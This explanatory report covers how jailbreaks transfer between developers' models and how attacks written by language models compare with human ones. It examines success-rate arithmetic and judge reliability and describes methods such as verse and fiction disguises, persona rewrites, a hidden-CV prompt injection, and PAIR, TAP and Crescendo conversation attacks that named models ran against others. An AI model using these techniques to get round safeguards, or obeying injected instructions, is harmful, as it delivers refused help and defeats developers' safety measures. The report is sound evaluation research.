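# How jailbreaks transfer between AI developers' models, and how attacks written by language models compare with human ones

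## What jailbreak transfer is and how attack success is counted

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The companies and research groups that train these models, called developers in this report, also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks found on one developer's model also work on other developers' models, and language models can now write jailbreaks themselves, including jailbreaks against other companies' models. Researchers usually report how often jailbreaks succeed as a percentage. What that percentage means depends on what the researchers kept the same from one model to the next, how many tries they allowed,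 and how they decided that a try had worked.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A model learns to refuse late in its training. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, it learns only to continue text, including text about explosives. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes the next steps in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers first train the model on good answers written by people. They then have people compare the model's own answers and reward it for the kind that people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Where people prefer a refusal, the model learns to refuse. It can still be capable of producing the answers it refuses to give, and attackers try to elicit them.

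Many developers also construct their own attacks and train the model to refuse them, a method called adversarial training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding styles that the training has not covered. Products often add other safeguards, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, so an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the product.

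*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, formally defines a successful jailbreak. An attacker takes a harmful request P that a model M refuses, applies a transformation T, and sends the result to the model, which returns a reply R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that R fulfils P. The judge compares R with P and never looks at the transformed text, because the transformation may have disguised the request beyond recognition. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model stops refusing when the request's surface form changes but its intent stays the same.

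A prompt injection is an input that makes a model disobey its legitimate instructions. Many applications give a model their own instructions and outside material in a single stream of text, and the model has no firm boundary between the two. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This injection is indirect because the candidate plants text for the model to read and never talks to it. The reply ("approved") looks harmless, so a test for prompt injection has to check whose instruction the model followed, whereas a test for jailbreaks checks what the reply contains.

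### Three experiments that go by the name of transfer

An attack transfers when it succeeds on a target model even though someone found it on another model, the source, or wrote it without a particular model in mind. NIST calls an attack transferable if it works on models beyond the one where the attacker found it, and universal if it works for many different requests. An attack can have one property without the other.

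Replay means sending an attack's exact text to another model to see whether that particular attack works there too. The best-known case is the adversarial suffixes of 2023, strings that researchers computed on open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and then appended to requests to closed ones. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They sent the resulting 10,329 texts to each of 20 open-weight models and collected ten replies per text from each model. This let them compare the models in all 380 pairings of source and target.

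The transfer rate depends on which attacks are counted. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts against a source model, 100 of them work there, and 30 of those 100 also work on the target. The transfer rate is 30% of the attacks that worked on the source model, or 3% of all the attacks written. How much a replayed attack adds also depends on how often the target complies with harmful requests when no attack is used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, complied with 24% of harmful requests that were put to it plainly, so a replayed attack that succeeded 30% of the time on such a target would have added little.

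Other studies run the same method afresh on each target, producing new text each time. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the target model itself rewords the request over several rounds. It succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with Vicuna, 4% with Qwen3-8B and none with Llama 2-7B. Because each model reworded the requests for itself, these figures don't measure whether a text that worked on Vicuna would have worked on either of the others. Larger comparisons between developers have the same limit. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) automatically made combinations from more than 60 common jailbreaks and tried them on leading companies' flagship models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, while numerous universal jailbreaks worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. These results are good evidence of how the safeguards compare against one set of attacks, but they don't establish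 whether a combination that worked on Gemini would have worked on Grok with the same wording.

In another kind of experiment, one developer's model writes attacks on another's. Nguyen and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B rewrite requests in persuasive language and sent them to Meta's Llama 2, which complied with 22% of them. Such an attack need not have worked on any other model first. The result depends on how well Qwen3-30B writes attacks and how well Llama 2 resists them. Of the three designs, only replay shows that a particular attack transfers from one model to another.

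### How a language model comes to write an attack

In the simplest arrangement, a language model rewrites each harmful request once, following a fixed instruction called a meta-prompt, and nobody revises the result. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a DeepSeek model to turn 1,200 requests into verse this way. The rewriting gets no feedback from any target model, so if the resulting prompts work on models from several developers, it cannot be because they were tuned to one of them.

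In a loop, by contrast, an attacker model proposes a prompt, a target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker revises the prompt. NIST describes this as the standard set-up. The loop requires neither access to the models' parameters nor human involvement. Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of PAIR, a well-known method of this type, in which the attacker pursued three separate lines of revision for up to three rounds each, so it could get up to nine replies from the target for one request. Some loops spread the attack over a whole conversation. Either way, the finished prompt is tailored to the target, so a high score in a loop is little evidence that replaying the same text on another model would work.

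Developers and researchers can also train the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdict as the reward. The attacker stores what it learns in its parameters and can use it against a new target. If it succeeds there, a method of attack has transferred, though the wording may be new each time. However, the attacker can also learn to exploit the judge's errors as well as the target's weaknesses, and its measured success rate will then be too high if the same judge also scores the final attacks.

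### What the success rate counts

Researchers summarise attacks by the attack success rate, or ASR. In its barest form it is a fraction:

ASR = number of successes ÷ number of cases tried

The trouble lies in what makes a case. Bisconti and colleagues divide the unsafe replies by all replies. Many other studies allow up to K attempts at each request and count the request as broken if any attempt works:

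ASR within K attempts = requests with at least one success ÷ all requests

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider the name "attack success rate" misleading, because the published figures generally give the share of attackers' goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked. The two shares are equal when there is one attempt per request, but the gap between them grows quickly with more attempts. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 5% chance and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, so an attack that works 5% of the time would succeed at least once on about 64% of requests.

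Adding attackers has the same effect as adding attempts. For example, ten attackers who each try each of 100 requests 20 times make 200 attempts per request, each with a 5% chance of success.

| What counts as one case | Successes and cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt | 1,000 of 20,000 | 5% |
| A request, for one attacker with 20 attempts | about 640 of 1,000 | 64% |
| A request, broken by any of the ten | practically 100 of 100 | nearly 100% |

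All three rows describe the same afternoon of attacks. A public competition that counts a request as broken if anyone breaks it will look much more successful than an automated attacker scored per attempt, even if the automated attacker is better.

The chance of success is seldom as uniform across requests as the formula assumes. If the same 5% average came from five requests where every attempt succeeds and 95 where none does, 20 attempts would still break only 5% of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this unevenness when they raised the temperature, the setting that makes a model's replies more random, on two Llama 2 models. The average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose because more requests went from almost no chance of succeeding to a small one.

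Published comparisons have got this wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival. The new method had 392 replies per request to pick from, while the rival had one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2-7B 160 requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Without the success rate for repeated plain requests, readers would credit a jailbreak with many successes that repetition alone could produce.

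So a success rate should be given with the number of attempts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers given ten tries succeed about half the time with prompt injections, a term it uses broadly for inputs designed to get round safeguards. If the tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that figure.

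### Who decides that an attack worked

Counting successful attacks requires judging every reply, and experiments produce far too many replies for people to read. The crudest automatic check searches for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if the reply contains none. Most recent work uses a judge model, a language model that classifies each reply as harmful or not. Some judge models are specially trained for the task, while others are ordinary chat models given a written rubric.

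The measured ASR can depend heavily on how replies are scored. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests translated into languages that are rare in training data, on three models, with 50 requests each. The phrase check gave an ASR of 96.0%, a specially trained classifier 62.7%, and Qwen3-30B with a published rubric 2.7%. The gap arose partly because some replies neither refused nor gave harmful help. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from Vicuna, the model had simply translated the request back into English. For the persuasive rewrites, the classifier was stricter than Qwen3-30B, giving an ASR of 6.7% compared with 52.7%, the highest average of any method under Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that Qwen3-30B also wrote those rewrites, which may have raised the ASR it gave them.

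Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies that human annotators had already labelled. The specially trained classifier found 97% of the harmful replies but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. Three small chat models with a rubric found 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful replies. These error rates imply that, for the same set of replies, the ASR would be about 45% using the human labels, about 53% using the classifier, and about 36%, 8% and 3% using the chat models. Gao did not tune the rubric, and larger judges with better rubrics may well do better. But a reader who sees 53% in one paper and 8% in another cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the attacks differed.

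Using the same judge throughout a study removes most of this problem, though not all of it. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured ASR = (share of harmful replies caught) × a + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − a)

and both shares can vary with the model under test. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that an attack really breaks half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. For one system the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, and the measured ASR is 60%. For the other the shares are 76% and 16%, and the ASR is 46%. They also cite a real instance: Claude 2.1 had a way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance, an error the same judges rarely made with other models. A gap of that size between two developers' models may therefore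 come from the judge, unless the researchers have checked its verdicts against human labels for each model separately.

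## Harmful requests rewritten by a language model under one fixed instruction

In 2023 and 2024, researchers began using language models to rewrite harmful requests in bulk. Some had the model write a persona for the target to adopt, and others had it paraphrase the request as a persuasive appeal. Bisconti and colleagues explain that a persona makes it unclear whether the target's rules still hold inside a fiction, while persuasion uses ordinary social influence, such as stressing how serious a situation is. Both approaches are still in use. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, recently used persuasive rewrites from Qwen3-30B. Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight open-weight models for the benchmark consortium MLCommons (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026) and found that role play and templates were the most successful type of attack, producing unsafe replies 35.7% of the time.

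The November 2025 poetry study belongs to the same line of work, but it uses verse, a style with no obvious connection to getting around a refusal.

### Twenty poems and 1,200 conversions

Bisconti and colleagues, based at Icaro Lab and Sapienza University in Rome, wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each contained a harmful request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, or loss of human control over AI systems. They sent the poems to 25 models from nine developers.

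They then took 1,200 English requests from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, with 100 in each of 12 categories ranging from violent crime to specialised advice. DeepSeek-R1 turned each request into a poem in a single pass, using five of the hand-written poems as examples of style. The team discarded fewer than 1% of the results because they no longer fit their category. Every model received each request once in prose and once in verse, which produced about 60,000 replies.

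Three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking) judged the replies by majority vote. Five people labelled 600 replies to check the models' judgements. The team reports strong agreement between the people and the models but gives no figure.

The hand-written poems drew unsafe replies 62% of the time. The 1,200 requests drew unsafe replies 8.08% of the time in prose and 43.07% in verse, roughly a fivefold rise. The paper's abstract gives rates up to 18 times higher, which matches one model, Qwen3-Max, whose rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. The increase was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%.

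The table gives the share of replies that the judges labelled unsafe. The hand-written column averages the paper's figures for each developer's models.

| Developer (models tested) | Requests in prose | Converted to verse | Hand-written poems | Hand-written ÷ converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (3) | 10% | 72% | 92% | 1.3 |
| Mistral AI (3) | 22% | 71% | 87% | 1.2 |
| Google (3) | 9% | 66% | 88% | 1.3 |
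| Alibaba's Qwen (2) | 6% | 62% | 80% | 1.3 |
| Moonshot AI (2) | 6% | 52% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Meta (2) | 8% | 47% | 70% | 1.5 |
| xAI (2) | 12% | 35% | 40% | 1.1 |
| OpenAI (5) | 2% | 9% | 26% | 3.0 |
| Anthropic (3) | 2% | 5% | 30% | 5.7 |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% | 1.4 |

The hand-written poems also give some direct evidence about transfer, because every model received the same 20 texts. The most successful poem worked on 21 of the 25 models, which must include models from at least seven developers, and the least successful worked on six models. Bisconti and colleagues publish only averages for the converted poems, which don't show whether the same poems succeeded across models or different poems succeeded on each one.

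### Whether people wrote better attacks than the model

The hand-written poems did better than the conversions against every developer's models. Their proportional lead was largest on the most resistant developers' models, nearly sixfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. In percentage points, however, the lead on Anthropic's models (25) was hardly larger than on Meta's or Google's (about 23). Anthropic's ratio is so high mainly because the conversions rarely succeeded against Claude, so the ratios don't by themselves show that human skill matters most against well-defended models.

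OpenAI's average also combines models with very different results. The company's two open-weight models answered 65% and 50% of the hand-written poems unsafely, compared with 23% and 9% of the conversions. On the three GPT-5 models, which were among the most resistant in the study, the hand-written poems succeeded in 3 of 60 attempts (5%) and the conversions in about 4%. The human advantage on resistant models therefore comes from Claude and the open-weight OpenAI models. On Claude, 18 of 60 hand-written attempts succeeded, compared with about one in twenty conversions, a difference too large to be chance.

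Even there, the gap may come from the different requests in the two sets rather than from who wrote the poems. The six hand-written poems about cyberattacks succeeded 78% of the time on average, which raises the overall figure for hand-written poems. The seven about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 45% for the conversions in the nearest AILuminate category. On that roughly matched topic, the hand-written poems lead by about 8 points, compared with 19 overall.

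Selection may account for more of the gap between the human poems' 62% success rate and the model conversions' 43%. Bisconti and colleagues call the human poems "manually curated", and the heading over their results refers to the "Top 20", but they don't say how many poems they wrote or how they chose these 20. The poems' success rates have a standard deviation of about 16 points. If a larger set varied that much, keeping only its best third would raise the average by about 18 points, nearly the whole gap. Nothing in the paper shows that the team selected this way. But the team tested essentially every model conversion, so any selection among the human poems would have favoured the human side.

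DeepSeek-R1 also had human poems to imitate, so its conversions were not independent of human work. The 43% comes from one converter making one attempt at each request. A better converter, or the same one with ten attempts, might have closed the gap. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of generating verse could give different figures.

The study also reports no success rate for prose versions of the 20 hand-written requests, so it's unclear how much the verse added. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gave Qwen3-14B 20 matched pairs of poems and prose requests from the same four areas of risk. The model replied unsafely to 7 of the poems and 6 of the prose versions. The paper doesn't state whether these were the original 20 poems, and the first study did not include Qwen3-14B. But when prose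 succeeds that often, a success rate for poems alone is weak evidence that verse helps.

Bisconti and colleagues describe verse as the only manipulation, but the meta-prompt that Sorokoletova and colleagues report told DeepSeek-R1 to disguise the request as well as put it into verse. If Bisconti and colleagues used the same meta-prompt, their 43% reflects the combined effect of verse and disguise. In a test on 30 pairs, adding rhyme to refused prose requests produced 7 unsafe replies. Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute all 7 to the rhyme displacing an incriminating word.

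### One model as converter, target and judge

DeepSeek-R1 converted the requests into verse, was one of the models tested with them, and helped to judge the replies, including its own. The other two judges were also among the models tested. A model might be unusually vulnerable to verse it wrote itself, or might judge its own replies too leniently.

The published figures show no sign of the first problem. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose by 54 points, while the rates of the two other DeepSeek models rose by 68 and 64. The evidence on leniency is less clear. All three judges had lower rates on the converted poems than the other open-weight models from the same developer. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was 39% and Kimi K2's was 65%. But these models differ in other ways, and DeepSeek-R1 had a higher rate than the other DeepSeek models on the prose requests, which is the opposite of what leniency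 toward itself would produce. Each judge also had only one of the three votes. The overlap probably did not cause the main effect, though it could have shifted individual models' figures.

In a clean comparison between human and machine writers, several people and several language models would turn the same requests into poems, with the same examples and the same number of tries. The researchers would test every poem, send the plain requests as often as the poems, and check that each poem kept the meaning of the original request. No converter or judge would also be a target.

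Maple and colleagues adopted that last rule for MLCommons' benchmark but broke it by mistake, leaving Qwen2.5-7B in the panel after it had helped to write an attack. They disclose the overlap and calculate that it could not have changed the model's grade.

Their judges were a bigger problem. On a set of 859 replies, most of them labelled by one person, the judges missed 16.4% of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that false alarm rate, a perfectly safe model would score 37.9%, but the benchmark's average under attack was 18.65%. The labelled replies must therefore have differed from the benchmark's replies, and the judges' error rate on the benchmark's replies is unknown. A reliable comparison would need human labels for a sample of the replies it counts, from each model and in each style.

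### How far "universal" fits

The title of the poetry study calls verse a universal jailbreak. NIST uses "universal" for an attack that works for many different requests, and the results support the claim fairly well in that sense. The share of unsafe replies rose in all 12 AILuminate categories, with increases ranging from 25 percentage points for sexual content to 45 for privacy.

The claim is too strong when applied to individual models. The rate rose on 24 of the 25, but GPT-5 Nano's increase, from about 10 unsafe replies in 1,200 to about 18, could be chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from about 27 to about 7, which is unlikely to be chance. The paper's discussion also overstates the result for Anthropic. It lists success rates of 45–55% for the Claude models on the hand-written poems, but the paper's table lists 10%, 35% and 45%.

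A low compliance rate does not necessarily indicate good safety training. The smallest model in the GPT-5 family complied least, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in a poem.

### The comparison with MLCommons' own jailbreaks

Bisconti and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier MLCommons release, version 0.5, which applied known jailbreak techniques to AILuminate requests. Those techniques raised the share of unsafe replies from 20.11% to 39.93%, an increase of 20 percentage points, compared with 35 for verse. They conclude that verse has a larger effect on models than the specialised techniques do.

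But the rates after the attack are almost the same in the two studies, at 40% and 43%. Verse has the larger increase because its prose baseline is much lower, 8% compared with 20%. That difference existed before any attack, so it must come from the models, the judges or the choice of requests. Bisconti and colleagues take their lower baseline as a sign that their judges set a higher bar for calling a reply unsafe. That may be right, but judges can set a lower bar for replies to verse than for replies to prose.

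MLCommons' later results show how unstable such comparisons are. In version 1.0, Maple and colleagues sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models and counted the results of 11 attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of less than 8 points, compared with 20 points earlier. Among the three smaller models, the increase was still about 21 points. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller overall increase as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judges had all changed. The same warning applies to verse, which nobody has yet tested with MLCommons' models and judges.

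### Other literary styles and newer models

The Rome group next tried fiction instead of verse. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short stories by hand, each with a request for literary analysis attached, and tested them on the same 25 models plus Gemini 3 Pro. They report an average success rate of 71.3%, and 47.5% on Anthropic's models. According to one table heading, the 71.3% is for the ten best-performing prompts, so the average for all 40 may be lower.

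*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) automated the approach. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote AILuminate requests in five styles, which included the earlier tales, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir, but not poetry. Each rewritten text was then placed in a fixed template that asked the target model to interpret it. Because every prompt included this task, the attack's success cannot be attributed to style alone. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and the results cover 31 models.

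The plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%, with averages for each style ranging from 37% to 65%. Success rates again varied widely by developer. Anthropic's models had the lowest, at 17%, followed by MiniMax's at 29% and OpenAI's and Qwen's at about 42%, while several developers' models were above 65%. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave unsafe replies to 16% of the rewritten requests, GPT-5.4 to 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 73%.

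Five models appear under the same names in this benchmark and the poetry study, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of machine rewriting and the hand-written poems.

| Model | Converted to verse | Hand-written poems | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 10% | 25.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.9% | 50% | 55.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.3% | 65% | 59.5% |
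| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.4% | 70% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.6% | 70% | 61.5% |

The newer rewrites did better than the verse conversions on all of these models, and on four of them they came within ten points of the hand-written poems. On Claude Haiku 4.5 they did better than the poems. The poor results of DeepSeek-R1's verse against resistant models therefore do not reflect a general limit on what a model can write in one pass. However, people designed the styles and the template, and the benchmark has no hand-written attacks for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the converter.

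The judging also makes these figures hard to compare. Galisai and colleagues told the judges to label a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain. The published instruction gives the judges only the reply, without the original request, so they can't tell whether the reply provides what the request sought. The same rules applied to the plain requests, but those mostly draw refusals, which are easy to label. A request for interpretation can also draw a long, harmless essay, which counts as a success for the attack if the judges are uncertain about it. DeepSeek V3.2 was again converter, target and judge.

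MLCommons' version 1.0 gives quite different results for two of the same models. Its attacks raised gpt-oss-120b's rate of unsafe replies by only 3.3 percentage points. Gemma 4 31B, which gave unsafe replies to 68% of the literary rewrites, gave fewer unsafe replies to MLCommons' attacks than to the plain requests. This may be because MLCommons uses published techniques, which developers have had time to train against, while the literary styles were new. Maple and colleagues say some models may also have failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judges may have failed to understand the replies, but their data do not establish the cause.

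### Replications and outside tests

The closest thing to a replication is by the same group. Sorokoletova and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B 1,197 AILuminate requests in prose and 1,200 verse conversions by DeepSeek-R1. The unsafe rate was 10.44% for the prose and 46.92% for the verse. People verified the judges' labels, so this result is firmer than the corresponding figure for any single model in the first study, but it still depends on the same converter and much the same method. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the verse experiment, and the results on newer models come from the other literary styles.

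*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (Queiroz, 2025) argues that researchers should test verse jailbreaks in Portuguese, which has its own metres and traditions of sung and improvised verse. The paper contains no experiment and leaves open whether models would be more or less vulnerable in Portuguese.

Its criticisms of the poetry study are more useful. Queiroz objects that language models both wrote most of the poems and judged the replies, that outsiders cannot inspect the poems, and that the study does not separate metre, rhyme and figures of speech. The first objection is reasonable, although the human labels partly answer it. The second is a real drawback of withholding dangerous material, and letting authorised reviewers see the poems, as MLCommons does with its attacks, would reduce it. Queiroz also says the study lacks results by model and by type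 of risk, but the study provides both.

The most careful outside evidence on rewording comes from a study of plainer changes than rewriting requests as verse. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models identical text, consisting of 370 harmful requests in five wordings: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. A Claude model judged the replies, and none of the five models tested came from Claude's developer. Its verdicts agreed closely with a person's on 185 replies, in both Chinese and English.

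No rewording was consistently more dangerous than the original wording. In 20 comparisons with the original, the unsafe rate changed by a statistically significant amount in six, and it fell in five of those. The indirect questions are the nearest equivalent to the verse conversions, because a language model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them under a fixed instruction. On DeepSeek-V3, they lowered the unsafe rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. Part of that drop came from rewrites that lost the original intent, which the judge found intact in only 82% of the indirect questions, compared with 92–94% for the other rewordings.

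These results don't contradict the poetry study, since Zhou and colleagues tested neither verse nor deliberate disguise. But they count against the idea that any unfamiliar wording will weaken a model's refusals. They also show why a study of machine rewriting needs to check what the rewritten requests still ask for.

Rewording did matter for individual requests. Between 5% and 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe reply in the original wording but an unsafe reply in at least one of the other four wordings. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the original wording five times on two of the models, with randomness set to its minimum, and got no new unsafe replies. An attacker who can try several wordings can thus get unsafe replies that repetition alone would not produce, even when none of the wordings is a better attack on average.

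## Language models that attack other developers' models in conversation

An attacker model working in a loop receives each refusal and writes another attempt, whereas the model that wrote the verse conversions was not given the targets' replies. Researchers have built such loops since 2023, often with an attacker and a target from different developers.

### From PAIR to whole conversations

Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in 2023. It runs an attacker, a target and a judge in a loop, and the target receives each prompt without any record of the ones it has already refused.

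Later methods changed parts of this loop. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several lines of revision at once and drops the weakest. Crescendo uses a single conversation that starts harmlessly and escalates. Researchers often test these loops alongside PAP, which rewrites a request persuasively without feedback. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared these three methods and PAIR, using similar numbers of queries. PAIR and TAP were the most successful overall, but Crescendo and PAP did better on some of the more robust targets.

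To test how much the judge matters, they also ran PAIR with the same attacker and different judges. The share of requests for which the attack succeeded within 25 attempts hardly changed, so PAIR's success depends mostly on the attacker. A better judge helped only when the attacker had to pick its single best prompt.

An attack loop that works on several developers' models shows that the method is general, but it doesn't show that any one prompt transfers. Replaying the same messages on another model could show that, but this is awkward for a conversation because the attacker's later messages respond to the first target's replies, and another target would have replied differently.

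### Four reasoning models against nine targets

The best-known experiment with whole conversations is in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026). It used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to attack nine target models. In each conversation, the attacker received one of 70 harmful requests as its goal and instructions on how to conduct the attack, then talked to the target for ten turns without further human help. This produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, and a reply earned 5 only if it gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

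The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got a reply with the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, which produced 360 replies in total. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 9% would be enough to produce the headline rate.

The results for individual models vary far more. The table includes 95% confidence intervals from Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver's 2025 preprint of the same study.

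| Model | Role | Requests with a top-scoring reply | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Attacker | 63 of 70 (90%) | 81–95% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Attacker | 61 of 70 (87%) | 77–93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacker | 50 of 70 (71%) | 60–81% |
| Qwen3 235B | Attacker | 9 of 70 (13%) | 7–23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Target | 63 of 70 (90%) | 81–95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Target | 50 of 70 (71%) | 60–81% |
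| Qwen3 30B | Target | 50 of 70 (71%) | 60–81% |
| GPT-4o | Target | 43 of 70 (61%) | 50–72% |
| o4-mini | Target | 24 of 70 (34%) | 24–46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Target | 23 of 70 (33%) | 23–45% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Target | 2 of 70 (3%) | 1–10% |

The counts in the table are the whole numbers of requests that match the percentages the study reports. A request appears to count toward an attacker's success rate if any of the nine targets fully answered it, and toward a target's if any of the four attackers got a full answer from it. DeepSeek-R1's 90% is therefore not its success rate against a typical target. It can have succeeded on at most two requests against Claude 4 Sonnet. Individual replies earned the top score much less often, from 2.31% of the time for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime.

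The experiment is still good evidence that an attack method can work across different developers' models. None of the attackers were OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic models, so every successful attack on GPT-4o, o4-mini, Llama and Claude came from another developer's model.

A control experiment shows that the conversations made a large difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3, which gave the most top-scoring replies, gave them to only about 4% of the requests. Each target had one chance to answer each direct request and 40 chances in the conversations, which would normally make the comparison unfair. But the models ran with randomness set to its minimum, so repeating the direct requests would probably have added little. Zhou and colleagues got no new unsafe replies when they repeated plain requests to two models.

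A second control, meant to test whether reasoning mattered, is weaker. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They conclude that reasoning is essential because only four of its 900 replies earned the top score. But the 900 replies cover only ten requests. If the four successes came from four different requests, DeepSeek-V3 would score 40% by the measure used for the main results, three times as much as Qwen3 235B, which is a reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 also had a higher average harm score than Qwen3 235B (0.89 compared with 0.55).

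The attackers were also somewhat less autonomous than the title suggests. They worked alone once a conversation had started, but the researchers had refined their instructions through extensive testing and suggested persuasive strategies in them. Most of the strategies the attackers used came from those instructions, and they did not appear able to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

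The judging is better than in many studies because the three researchers scored 100 random replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the model judges'. However, some models had more than one role. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, and Grok 3 was a target and a judge.

### Attackers that refuse or change sides

Qwen3 235B's 13% is a poor measure of its ability to attack, because the model often told the target its strategy, which made the attack easy to recognise. It also confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

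The more successful attackers had a milder form of the problem. DeepSeek-R1 often stopped on ethical grounds once it had identified the target's answer as harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop. Harm scores were averaged over all ten turns, which lowered the scores of attackers that stopped after succeeding. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, so it had the highest average, although DeepSeek-R1 got full answers to slightly more requests.

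Many models refuse to attack at all. The team behind *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried several as attackers and found that only the Qwen3 family complied consistently. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the same obstacle for attackers that write prompt injections. A measured success rate therefore combines two things:

measured ASR = (share of attacks the attacker carries out) × (success rate of those attacks)

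An attacker that carried out only 20% of its assignments but succeeded in 90% of those would have an overall success rate of 18%. A less skilled attacker that carried out every assignment and succeeded in 30% would look stronger.

A figure that counts the attacking model's refusals shows what an unmodified chatbot will do for an attacker. Excluding refusals is more useful for estimating how capable an attacker could be, because people can retrain open-weight models to stop refusing. An open-weight model's refusals therefore give its targets little protection against anyone willing to do that retraining.

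### How success depends on both models' capability

Panfilov and colleagues took the second approach. They retrained 22 open-weight models to stop refusing and used them as attackers against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested more than 600 pairings. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. The retraining changed the attackers' scores by at most four percentage points.

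For each pairing, the researchers ran one or more of the four methods on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and kept the result of the most successful method. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 50 requests on which the attacker succeeded within about 25 attempts. A judge that took no part in the attacks scored every reply.

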